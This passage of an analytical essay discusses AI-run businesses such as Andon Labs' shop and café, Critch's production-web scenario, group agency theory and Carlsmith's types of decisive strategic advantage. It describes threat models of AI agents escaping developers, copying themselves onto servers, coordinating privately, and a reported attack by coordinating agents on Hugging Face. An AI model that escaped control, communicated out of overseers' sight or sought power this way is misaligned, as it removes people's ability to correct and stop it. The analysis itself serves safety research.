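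People were also more involved in Luna's best-known decision, the firing of an employee, than the headlines suggested. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI manager dismissing someone. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its attendance policy. News Anyway reports that Andon Labs' staff prompted Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit, then reviewed and carried out the dismissal. LobsterBlog, citing TIME, adds that Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. Without the staff's prompting, the employee would probably have kept the job longer.

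Luna has no legal standing of its own. Andon Labs signed the lease, formally employs the workers and owns the company behind the shop. Luna spends from an account that Andon Labs filled and could close. Software can hold digital currency without a bank, as the companies in Critch's story do, but if a landlord wants dollars and a signature, somebody has to provide them. That is a weak safeguard, because one person who signs whatever the software sends would be enough to get around it.

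Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done worse. Its agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, started in April with $21,000. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor seating, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Andon Labs says it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Mona also ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026). When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded.

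The café continued to struggle after a later switch to an OpenAI model. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and stopped ordering fresh food. By November the café's only food was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. People came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. Ending the waste this way reduced the profit that Mona was supposed to earn.

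Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in the autumn. On many of those days, the fees for running the AI model alone equalled or exceeded the takings. In the terms of the input-output table, the café used up more than it produced once the coffee, rent and baristas are counted. A busier café could spread the cost of its AI manager over more customers, and AI may become cheaper, so this is weak evidence of what a large firm would pay.

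A tiny shop that opened as an experiment is also not a fair test of what AI can do for an established business. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the startup that owns it. Publicity can bring in customers who would never visit an ordinary shop, and it can make a loss acceptable to the owner. Andon Labs plans to keep the shop open for all three years of its lease, which a shopkeeper who lived off the shop's income could hardly afford if it lost money.

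None of these businesses has run without people, although that is the stated goal. A job advertisement for Andon Labs on the website of Y Combinator, one of its investors, says the company builds organisations "without humans in the loop". The consultant Ashish Chandra argues that big companies are already drifting towards the "Zero Person Company" as they let software set prices, judge credit risks and choose suppliers. He names no company that operates without people, and his examples are all of decisions moving from people to software.

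### Why people may be unable to stop firms that still need them

Even if AI-run firms can't survive without people, workers may not be able to refuse to work for them, because people may also depend on the firms.

People could become unable to shut down AI-run firms safely while those firms still depend on human workers. Suppose AI-run firms grow, transport and sell most of a country's food, but need 20,000 human technicians to maintain their power stations and data centres. If all the technicians stopped work, the firms could keep running for two months before too much equipment broke down. The shops would be empty in a week, though, and people could not get food from their own farms until the next harvest. The technicians' families would go hungry long before the firms had to stop.

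The technicians would also have to act together. A technician who refuses to work loses a good salary, and the firms can train a replacement. If half the technicians stayed at work, the firms might keep the most important equipment running.

In version 1c of the production web, officials can't shut the companies down without a civil war. The same would be true if the companies still employed thousands of people, who would have another reason to side with them.

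A network could also be self-sufficient and easy to stop. For example, robot-run mines, power stations and factories on an uninhabited island could make everything they need and sell nothing. A government could bomb the island without causing shortages on the mainland. The danger from such a network would depend on how well it could defend itself and how far it had spread by the time a government decided to act.

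People could therefore lose the ability to stop AI-run firms well before those firms could operate without people. Until then, technicians would have the same protection the valley's miners once had, because the firms would need their work, but the millions of people whose work the firms didn't need would have none. Human extinction, the ending Critch describes, would be a disaster for firms that still relied on human technicians, but they might cause it anyway if they failed to foresee it.

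Both kinds of dependence come in degrees. People's dependence on the firms is best measured by how long they would need to replace what the firms provide and what they would lose in the meantime. If Andon Labs closed its café tomorrow, Stockholm would lose a café that makes fewer than ten sales a day. People depend far more on some ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The airlines couldn't simply go back to working without computers. They recovered over the following days because technicians could restart the machines by hand, often one at a time. If the airlines had already replaced those technicians with software running on the same computers, nobody would have been there to restart the machines.

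## Whether a network of firms can itself be an agent

A network of AI-run firms could become impossible to stop even if it has no purpose of its own. Each company in Critch's stories plausibly has an objective, but it is less clear whether the network does. If it does, people could try to find out what that objective is, bargain with the network or hold it responsible. If it doesn't, they can only deal with the individual companies or change the conditions under which the companies compete.

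Philosophers have debated a similar question about companies, courts and states. They call a collective a group agent if it has something like beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them.

### What an agent needs

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can all be agents. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they first set out three conditions that they consider necessary and together sufficient for agency, then argue that groups can meet them. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work like desires. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, in light of what it believes.

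Their opening example is a small robot that aims to keep cylinders upright. When it detects a cylinder lying on its side, it stands the cylinder up. The robot doesn't need feelings or consciousness to count as an agent in this sense.

The states also have to be consistent with one another. If the robot's sensors indicated that a cylinder was both standing and lying down, the robot couldn't tell whether to push it. List (2021) points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that a group agent or an AI system has to be reasonably rational as a whole and revise its beliefs in response to new information.

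Many collectives fail these conditions. List's examples include pedestrians who happen to be on a street at the same moment, workers on strike, and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. The strikers and villagers may share an intention and all gain from cooperating, but the individuals remain the agents. Trade is also a form of cooperation, so the firms in the production web don't make it an agent just by working together.

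### How a court can contradict itself

A group may not be able to form its beliefs simply by having its members vote on each question. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer compensation. He owes it if and only if he had a contract with her and broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the builder break it? | Does he have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
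| **Judge B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent, which legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) generalised it as the "discursive dilemma" and argued that it will arise for any group that commits itself to purposes.

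The problem can build up over several meetings. Suppose a sailing club can't afford a new boat unless it raises its fees or cuts other spending. Anna wants to keep fees the same, buy the boat and make cuts. Ben wants to keep fees the same and doesn't want the boat or the cuts. Carla wants to raise fees, buy the boat and avoid cuts. The club votes to keep fees the same in January, to buy the boat in March and to avoid cuts in June, each time by two to one. Each member's plan is sensible, but the club has voted for a boat it can't afford.

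Pettit concludes that a group with purposes has to apply reason to its decisions as a group, because it isn't enough for each member to be reasonable. In June, the club's treasurer would have to tell the members that their earlier votes require them to make cuts.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty, because List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet four requirements at once. The rule must work for any consistent views the members hold and give every member the same weight. It must decide each question only from the votes on that question, using the same method for every question. Its answers must also be complete and consistent.

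Exactly two of the three judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that the builder broke it, and two accept that he doesn't have to pay. Because each statement has two supporters, the rule must treat all three alike. If it accepts them all, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the court also contradicts itself, because it holds that the builder must pay although he had no contract and broke nothing.

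Organised groups avoid this by giving up one of the requirements. The court could vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the builder broke it, and draw the conclusion that follows. The builder would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think he doesn't have to. A committee could let its chair decide, which gives up equal weight. It could also leave a question open unless nearly everyone agrees, which gives up completeness.

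This is why a group's views can differ from its members' views. The court's judgment still depends entirely on what the judges think, but nobody can work out its view on the builder's debt by counting how many judges share it. List and Pettit take this as support for treating some groups as agents in their own right, without supposing that a group has anything mysterious beyond its members.

Critics reply that members don't always vote for what they believe. If the court votes only on the contract and the breach, Judge C can save the builder from paying by voting that he didn't break the contract, although she thinks he did. The court then records a finding that two of its three judges disbelieve. Someone who treated the court as a single mind would look for the evidence that had persuaded it, when in fact one judge had voted against her own belief to get the outcome she wanted.

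The objection shows that an observer sometimes has to look inside a group to explain what it does. But people who deal with the court can often ignore the judges' motives, because the builder doesn't have to pay either way. The objection is more serious when members constantly manipulate the outcome, since the group may then contradict itself too often for anyone to predict what it will do.

### Companies, cartels and markets

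A company meets List and Pettit's conditions fairly easily. Its accounts and sales forecasts represent how things are, its budget and targets represent how it wants them to be, and it acts when its staff sign contracts or build factories. It also has ways of noticing contradictions. If the sales department promises delivery in March and the factory plans for May, somebody has to change one of the dates.

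Replacing the managers with software needn't change this. List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, in which people and their procedures do the work of electronic hardware. He expects technology to blur the boundary between the two. A company whose plans sit in one AI system might even contradict itself less often than one whose managers don't talk to each other.

Cartels differ in how well they can act as a unit. Companies that agree on a price and then secretly undercut each other have no reliable way of doing so. The cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive, in the 1990s was more structured. Its members reported their sales every month, and a company that sold more than its share was supposed to buy from one that had sold less. The cartel therefore had a shared record, a common target and a way to correct departures from it, which brings it closer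 to a group agent, though each member kept its own interests and could leave.

The German petrol stations that adopted pricing software had none of these, since they kept no common record and had no common plan.

Markets can correct some inconsistencies. Suppose one contract pays €1 if a strike closes a port in May, another pays €1 if it doesn't, and they sell for 60 and 50 cents. A trader can sell both for €1.10, pay out €1 whatever happens and keep 10 cents. As traders do this, the combined price falls back towards €1. People say that "the market believes" a strike is likely when the first price is high, and the prices do contain information about how likely it is.

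A market's goals are harder to identify than a company's. If smokers gave up cigarettes tomorrow, tobacco companies would probably try to win them back, since the companies want to sell cigarettes. The market as a whole would supply fewer cigarettes and more of whatever people bought instead. Its output reflects its customers' goals, weighted by how much money each has.

### Where the production web falls short

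Each firm in Critch's production web meets the conditions for agency, much as an ordinary company does. Together the firms have many beliefs about ore, energy and demand, and they act on the world on an enormous scale. But the story doesn't mention any way of combining their plans or resolving conflicts between them.

The web of automated firms may also lack a goal. A control loop keeps its production speeding up, but nothing in a market stores a target for production the way a thermostat stores a temperature. If customers came to prefer furniture that takes a carpenter a month to make, competition would reward slow carpenters. Competition within the web would still reward speed, because most customers there are other automated firms, but that doesn't give the web a goal beyond those of its firms.

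In his exchange with Critch, Christiano argued that the production web doesn't need its member firms to value production for its own sake, as long as they produce. Companies already produce for other reasons, such as earning money for shareholders. If something in the web did come to value production for its own sake, he could see two explanations. Somebody might have handed decisions to an AI system with the wrong goals, which is an ordinary alignment failure. Or a new goal-directed entity might have formed across many firms, distinct from each firm and from the web. Christiano complained that Critch hadn't described what such an entity would be like or how it would form.

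Christiano said that monopolies in the web would charge each other whatever price earned them the most, as monopolies do now. Critch replied that automated companies negotiate faster and more creatively, so two monopolies could well agree to charge each other less if both gained.

An invented example supports him. One company has a monopoly on ore, which it mines for €2 a tonne, and another has a monopoly on the metal made from it. A tonne of ore makes a tonne of metal at no further cost, and customers buy 10 − *p* tonnes at a price of €*p* a tonne. If each company sets the price that earns it the most, ore sells for €6 a tonne and metal for €8, and customers buy 2 tonnes. The ore company earns €8 and the metal company €4. If the ore company instead sells ore at €2 a tonne and charges the metal company a fixed fee of €10, the metal company lowers its price to €6 and production doubles to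 4 tonnes. Both companies are better off, with the ore company earning €10 and the metal company €6.

Better bargaining can therefore increase production even if no one wants more production for its own sake. But the example doesn't answer Christiano's question, because the two companies are still separate agents with separate goals, and either would drop the arrangement if it stopped being profitable. The three factory-building DAOs in version 1d are similarly separate, since each fortifies its sector of the Earth in case the others attack.

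### How the web could become an agent

The network would come closer to being an agent if its firms built shared institutions. They might begin with a clearing house that records their trades and settles their debts, because that is cheaper than checking every partner's accounts. Later they might let the clearing house forecast demand for electricity and decide who gets how much. If two firms planned to use the same power line, it would make one of them change its plans. The network would then have a common record, a common procedure and a way of resolving contradictions, and the clearing house could pursue targets that no single firm had set.

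Some philosophers object to Pettit's account on the grounds that a group would already have to be an agent to decide to adopt such a procedure. The firms wouldn't face this problem, because each could join the clearing house separately for its own reasons.

A network like this could do something that none of its firms wanted. Suppose three firms agree that the clearing house will cut off a town's electricity if power is scarce, factories would pay more for it and the contract allows the cutoff. They vote separately on whether each condition is met.

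| | Is power scarce? | Would factories pay more? | Does the contract allow it? | Would this firm cut off the town? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Firm 2** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Firm 3** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Every firm would leave the town's power on, but the clearing house cuts it off. Nobody has disobeyed, and the firms' AI systems might be serving them faithfully. The firms could prevent this by also holding a binding vote on whether to cut off the town, but then the network would again be unable to give consistent reasons for what it does.

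If all the firms ran on copies of one AI model, they might give the same answers, and the dilemma would rarely arise. The network would then be more consistent but would also repeat the model's mistakes. Copies can still disagree if they work for different owners or see different information.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face have already built a simple version of such institutions, with shared files and rules for vetoing changes. Philosophers have paid more attention to whether a single AI system resembles a company than to whether many systems together form an agent. List noted in 2021 that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems mostly examine how the agents interact, and less often ask whether the whole system becomes an agent too. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a University of Oxford philosophy workshop, covered what AI systems and group agents have in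 common and what happens when groups include AI systems. The production web goes beyond both themes because it would be a group of companies that themselves consist mostly of software.

### Prediction and shorthand

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's looser test, something is an agent if people can usefully predict much of its behaviour by treating it as one. The easiest way to guess a chess program's next move is to assume it wants to win, whereas assuming that a volcano has goals does little to help predict what it will do. Deborah Tollefsen and others apply this approach, called interpretivism, to groups. List thinks successful prediction is good evidence that something is an agent, but that there is more to being one.

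An interpretivist could count the web as an agent without finding a clearing house in it. Treating the web as something that wants to produce more would correctly predict that when a country demands human managers, production moves elsewhere. But competition between selfish firms would also move production elsewhere, so the correct prediction can't show that the web is an agent.

The two views make different predictions when a firm could help the whole web at its own expense. Suppose a steelmaker invents a process that would double every steelmaker's output. If the web were a single agent that wanted production, the steelmaker would give the process away. If the web is a market of selfish firms, the steelmaker will keep the process secret or sell it, as Christiano expected of manufacturers in rival countries. Unless firms gave such advantages away, the interpretivist would have little reason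 to call the web an agent. We can also explain events by the structure of a market, as tkgilbert recommended, without treating the market as an agent.

Other sceptics go further and treat all talk of group beliefs and goals as shorthand. To them, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" means that its managers, directors or shareholders intend to. List replies that economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, just as scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. He argues that if the best explanations of a group's behaviour have to treat it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one. He compares this to believing in gravity because physics requires it.

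The argument depends on the claim that nothing simpler would do, and List limits it to groups for which this is true. It works well for a company, because describing every employee's intentions would be hopeless and would miss the plan they are carrying out. But a list of firms, their goals and the pressure on them seems to describe the production web fully, so the argument is weak there.

Critch's position is closer to the sceptics' than his language sometimes suggests. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he offers an informal definition for readers who would like to view these processes as agents. Such an agent runs on other agents, which he calls its hosts, and must meet two conditions. Its boundary must cut across the boundaries of its hosts, so that it consists of parts of several hosts. It must also tend to keep functioning when somebody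 interferes with one of them.

The production web would meet both conditions, since its firms are separate and competitors replace any that fail. But a traffic jam arguably meets them too, and it has no goals. The definition starts from something people already regard as an agent and describes how it is spread over its hosts, so it doesn't help decide whether the web has beliefs or goals. Critch thinks that treating such processes as agents would cause more confusion than it is worth, and recommends looking instead for control loops that run through several agents.

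Critch does leave room for a process that learns. He reports that Russell, in conversations about his book *Human Compatible*, described learning what people want as a problem that a technological society has to solve through the behaviour of all its members. Critch adds that, to the extent that agent-agnostic processes can learn anything, learning human values is as much a problem for them as for a single AI system. Competition resembles learning in that methods that work spread and others disappear. But a process can adapt this way without having goals, as when bacteria become resistant to a drug.

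### What depends on the answer

If the web isn't an agent, it makes little sense to look for its aim. Critch quotes an argument by AI Impacts, a research group, that outcomes result from how participants' choices interact and needn't reflect any one participant's values. In its example, Bob uses AI that gives him a great business while the AI gets control of the future. That result depends on both Bob's willingness to make the trade and the AI's goals. Similarly, someone could know the goals of every firm in the web and find that none included human extinction.

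Bargaining also requires somebody who can make a promise and keep it. Suppose governments offer cheap electricity to AI-run firms that stop buying farmland. A chief executive can sign an agreement that binds her company even after she leaves. But nobody can sign for the whole network, and a firm that signed for itself might lose business to firms that kept buying farmland. If the network had a clearing house that could cut off firms that broke their word, governments could make a deal with the network through it.

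That would also make the network more dangerous. Without a common plan, it would probably defend itself badly, because each firm would prefer the others to pay for fighting a new law. A clearing house could collect the money and organise the campaign. So a government that encouraged AI-run firms to form a body it could negotiate with would also be helping them organise against it.

Blame requires more than agency. List thinks an agent can bear responsibility only if it can judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, has the information to do so, and controls which option it takes. A dog has goals but can't make such judgments. Many companies arguably can, since they have ethics committees and compliance departments and can answer people who challenge what they did. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) argues that organised collectives of this kind can be responsible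 in ways that don't reduce to their members' responsibility.

List uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show why this matters. The ferry capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Under Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which List adopts, a gap exists when something that is an agent in only a minimal sense causes harm, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

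The production web might not meet even this definition, because it may not be an agent in the minimal sense. If it isn't, a catastrophe it caused would be more like a flood made worse by thousands of badly maintained drains, and many people would share the blame. The web would also be hard to punish. A court can fine a company because the company has its own money, but everything in the web belongs to one firm or another.

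To prevent such gaps, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can bear responsibility themselves or somebody has formally accepted it for them. People could also be responsible because they ran, approved or designed a system. Where the systems cannot be made responsible, he suggests that their owners could be liable for any harm, even if the owners did nothing wrong.

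Other philosophers doubt parts of this. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents differ too much for corporate responsibility to be a good model for AI. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, considers it too onerous to require AI systems to be moral when there are other ways to check their quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability work only by relying on principles that people already have good reason to accept for sharing responsibility within groups.

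List's proposal would at least ensure that someone answered for each firm's decisions. It would do less about harm that no single firm causes. If thousands of firms each bought a little farmland and food became unaffordable as a result, every owner could truthfully say that people would have gone hungry even if that owner had bought nothing.

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires a holder, so whether the network of firms is an agent also affects whether it could ever have one.

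## Whether "strategic advantage" can describe the outcome

Besides a holder, Bostrom's definition requires somebody to dominate, a contest that the advantage would decide, and a choice about whether to use it. From 1945 to 1949, for example, the United States government held the advantage as the only one with nuclear weapons. Its main rival was the Soviet Union, the contest would have been a war, and President Truman could choose whether to threaten one. The United States had so few bombs that it probably couldn't have dominated the world with them, but it makes sense to ask whether it could have.

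The term "strategic advantage" makes much less sense for the production web. No firm in it comes close to dominating the others, and the firms have no common body that could hold an advantage for all of them, unless they build something like the clearing house. For most of the story, the firms compete with each other, and people are their customers, owners and, at first, employees. People become opponents only at the end, when they want to shut the firms down and find the factories too well defended. By then they have already lost control. In Bostrom's account, an agent gains the advantage first, and people lose control when the agent uses it.

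The web also has no firm that can choose to spare humanity, as a single agent with the power to disempower it could. If one firm stops buying farmland, its competitors buy the land instead.

World domination would also end the competition, because an agent that achieved it would be a singleton and could solve coordination problems. In the production web, people are harmed because the competition continues and nobody has the power to coordinate everyone. Saying that the web has a decisive strategic advantage would wrongly imply that somebody has that power.

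### Carlsmith's four types

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dropped the requirement that a decisive strategic advantage have a single holder. He was examining the claim that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try" because they couldn't learn from a fatal failure. He suggested that this try begins once AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried, so that people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguished four types of decisive strategic advantage and considered whether people could prevent AI systems from ever having each one.

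With a unilateral advantage, one AI agent could take over without help from any other, so catastrophe would follow if it tried. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent such an advantage, and plausibly could, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system. That would be harder if one system started far ahead or could quickly copy and improve itself.

Whether "strategic advantage" can describe the outcome depends largely on what counts as one agent. Carlsmith treats copies of an AI system as a single agent if they share a history and want the same things for the world. By this reasoning, an altruist's clones would work for the same cause, while a selfish person's clones would each look after themselves. Ten thousand firms run by copies of one model would therefore be ten thousand agents if each copy served only its own firm.

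A set of AI agents has a coordination advantage if they could take over together and would be able to coordinate the attempt. Catastrophe requires all of them to try. Carlsmith expects this type of advantage to be harder to prevent, because people will probably use some AI agents to restrain others. A bank might need a superhuman AI to defend its computers against a superhuman AI hacker, and an army might need AI weapons to face an enemy that has them. Each system would help keep the others in check, but together they could overpower the people relying on them.

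People could delay this by relying more on non-agent tools whose workings they can verify, or by keeping agents from communicating privately. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to prevent private communication, since OpenAI had meant its agents to work alone. Carlsmith thinks some set of agents will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually if AI development doesn't slow down.

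AI agents could also disempower people without coordinating. A set of agents has a short-term correlation advantage if people would lose power when all the agents sought power "in problematic ways" within a fairly short period. It has a long-term correlation advantage if people would lose power even when the agents' attempts were spread over a longer period. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from its developer and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first or even as its enemy.

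The timing of AI agents' attempts to gain power matters, as it does with withdrawals from a bank. A bank may fail if a third of its depositors withdraw their money in the same week, but if they do so over two years, it has time to collect on its loans and attract new customers. Many AI agents are unlikely to seek power in the same week by chance, but a war or natural disaster could give them all an opportunity at once, and one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join in.

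Carlsmith considers a short-term correlation advantage even harder to prevent than a coordination advantage, because cutting off communication between agents wouldn't be enough. He thinks a long-term one is easier to prevent, since people would have time to notice each attempt and correct it. He admits that both stretch the concept of strategic advantage somewhat, because the agents needn't share a strategy.

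### Whether obedient firms fit any of the four types

All four definitions describe what would happen if AI systems tried to take power, so they can apply even if no system ever tries. Suppose obedient AI systems run nearly every farm, power station and bank, each on behalf of its owners. If they all turned against people in the same week, people would probably lose. The systems therefore have a short-term correlation advantage, and perhaps a coordination advantage too. But people in the production web can lose control without any system using such an advantage, in which case the advantage doesn't cause the loss.

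A long-term correlation advantage comes closest to describing the cause, because it covers many systems that gain power separately over years. But it may not cover obedient firms, because the power-seeking must be "problematic", and Carlsmith's examples of that are systems that escape and copy themselves without permission. An AI system that buys a field because its owners told it to is acting with permission. If problematic power-seeking has to be unauthorized, the web of obedient firms falls outside all four types.

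One could instead count any behaviour that contributes to human disempowerment as problematic. Obedient firms would then fit, but the definition would amount to little more than the claim that people lose power if firms do enough of the things that take power from them. The narrower reading also suits Carlsmith's aim of identifying when people's survival starts to depend on AI systems' motives, whereas in the web every system could have exactly the motives its owners want.

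The line may be less clear in practice. If thousands of AI chief executives each took a little more freedom than their boards would knowingly allow, the result would be a slow version of Carlsmith's uncoordinated power-seeking. Christiano, who thinks the systems in Critch's stories are misaligned, could describe the production web this way. But competitive pressure would still weaken Carlsmith's hope that people would use the extra time to correct each system.

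A reader who replied to Carlsmith expected competition to favour arrangements with less human control as AI becomes more capable. The reader thought AI systems would gain a decisive advantage only later, as a result, and wanted researchers to focus on people losing control, whether or not any AI takes it.

### What people would lose

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, warns against assuming that people lose whatever power AI gains. Gaining power over someone does reduce that person's power, but becoming able to do more often takes nothing from others. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer can do more than before, and so can her patients. Similarly, an AI-run steelmaker doesn't make anyone weaker just by doubling its output, but it would if it took something people need, such as land.

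Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. He contrasts it with the power of a coach who decides how a team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left people to flourish on Earth, people would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales leaves open whether this outcome counts as disempowerment.

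In the production web scenario, disenfranchisement comes first, while people are still growing richer, and incapacitation follows when farmland and drinking water run short. Domination by AI systems might never happen. Bales argues that AI systems would have reason to seek power over people only in a "Goldilocks zone", in which they are strong enough to control people but can still use human labour or still have something to fear from human resistance. Firms beyond that zone could buy the farmland without seeking power over people.

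Bales thinks AI systems with modest goals are unlikely to cause severe disempowerment because they need few resources. He adds in his footnotes that many such systems could together leave people without necessities, as locusts strip an area of vegetation. He sets this aside because interactions between many systems would need their own paper, so his main argument doesn't cover the case Critch describes.

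*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this standard, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook lacks control over his dinner. The definition doesn't depend on who gains power, so people can lose control because AI disrupts what they are doing, even if no AI gains control of anything.

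Chin and colleagues say that whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They also need a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides on a response and carries it out. The loop must be powerful and flexible enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, and its parts must pursue sufficiently compatible goals. Different parts of this arrangement fail in Critch's stories. In version 1a, regulators can't see what the companies are doing. In version 1c they can, but countries pursue conflicting goals, and officials end up with no workable response.

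This definition is so broad that people were losing control long before AI, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that one group can have control while another has lost it. A claim that "humanity" has lost control should therefore specify which people can no longer achieve which goals. The reader who replied to Carlsmith asked whether any group today has the kind of control that AI is supposed to take away. The reader suggested that if none does, it might be better to speak of a failure to gain control.

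*Gradual Disempowerment* sets a more modest standard, meaningful influence, but doesn't measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates two quantities that are easy to confuse: how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. In late 1943, Danes under German occupation had little influence over how their country was run but a good chance of regaining it, and they did so in 1945. Citizens of a country with free elections could have a lot of influence now but a poor chance of keeping it if the last people who could run the power grid without AI were retiring.

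Another approach is to ask what people can guarantee themselves regardless of what anyone else does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a formal model to connect this idea with older theories of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl said that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something he wouldn't otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added that power can also keep options from being considered, which the model represents as a decline in what a person can guarantee.

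Dahl's definition requires someone who exercises power, but guarantees can decline without anyone doing so. Suppose a town stores enough grain to feed itself for three months, so it can guarantee that nobody will starve this winter if its suppliers fail. If it sells the grain because imports are cheaper, it loses that guarantee, even though no one has threatened it and food is still plentiful.

### Whether domination needs a dominator

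Political philosophers disagree about whether people can be dominated without anyone dominating them. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that Pettit and Frank Lovett think domination always involves a master, either a person or an organised group, who dominates merely by being able to interfere at will. By this account, an AI system with a unilateral advantage would dominate everybody before it did anything, even if it were kind. The production web wouldn't dominate anyone, because it has no master.

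Rafeeq Hasan argues in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) that institutions themselves can dominate people, as the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. William Clare Roberts finds a related idea in Karl Marx, that a manufacturer has to make what is most profitable, whatever he thinks is best to make, or go out of business. He can challenge the market only by offering something better or cheaper, which keeps the market going. The hammer manufacturer who replaces his staff with robots is in a very similar position.

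Pettit and Lovett's side replies that institutions give people the means to dominate but don't themselves dominate. Hasan objects that this removes the essential difference between a slaveholder, whose power comes from law and custom, and a robber with a gun. The reply works better for slavery than for the production web. Every slave had an owner with legal power over them, but competition between firms in the web may harm people even when no single firm has power over them.

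Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, notes that theories of structural domination rely on workers having "no reasonable alternative" to selling their labour to capitalists, but do not make clear what this means. The same question arises for firms. A furniture maker that refuses to automate and survives at a third of its former size has an alternative, but it is unclear whether that alternative is reasonable.

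### Five cases compared

The table applies these concepts to five cases. Its answers assume that the AI systems succeed where they try to take power and that people can't reverse the outcome.

| Case | Does anyone hold Bostrom's advantage? | Which of Carlsmith's types causes the loss? | Do people lose their influence for good? | Who or what dominates people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One dominant AI** | Yes, the AI | Unilateral | Yes | The AI |
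| **A coalition of AIs** | Only if the coalition counts as one holder | Coordination | Yes | The coalition |
| **Uncoordinated power-seekers** | No | Short-term or long-term correlation | Yes | Each AI dominates the people it controls |
| **Obedient firms in competition** | No | None | Yes | Nobody, or the market, depending on the theory |
| **A flash war** | No | None | Yes, because they die | Before the war, perhaps each country dominates the other |

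The last cell depends on another dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Andreas Schmidt argues that two equally matched gunslingers dominate each other, since each could kill the other at will. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that complaints of domination are about unequal status, so equals can't dominate each other. Either way, neither country in the flash war has a decisive strategic advantage, because each can destroy the other but can't survive doing so.

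Only the term "lasting disempowerment" fits all five cases. Because it fits them all, it doesn't identify the cause, which may differ from case to case.

### What each choice makes easier to notice

Carlsmith extends strategic advantage to sets of agents, which helps people notice danger before any AI system misbehaves. A government could ask how many AI systems would have to fail or rebel in the same week to stop its food supply. It would look for agents that can communicate privately and AI systems that only other AI systems can check.

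The extension can also make the concept apply too widely. Keith Dowding pointed out that some coalition could always stop any given person from doing what she wants, so if every possible coalition dominates, everyone is always dominated. Carlsmith notes that some groups of people already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage, at least within a single country. Much of the comfort others feel must come from something other than those groups' inability to act.

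Lovett answers Dowding by counting only "latent teams", whose members have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. Diners in an expensive restaurant can expect the staff and each other to help remove a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet, but students who dislike their professor can't usually expect their classmates to help drive her out. Carlsmith's coordination type similarly requires that the agents be able to coordinate. By this test, the agents on OpenAI's message board were a latent team, since most of those active during the attack joined in with little persuasion. The firms in the production web are not a latent team, so the test would give no warning about them.

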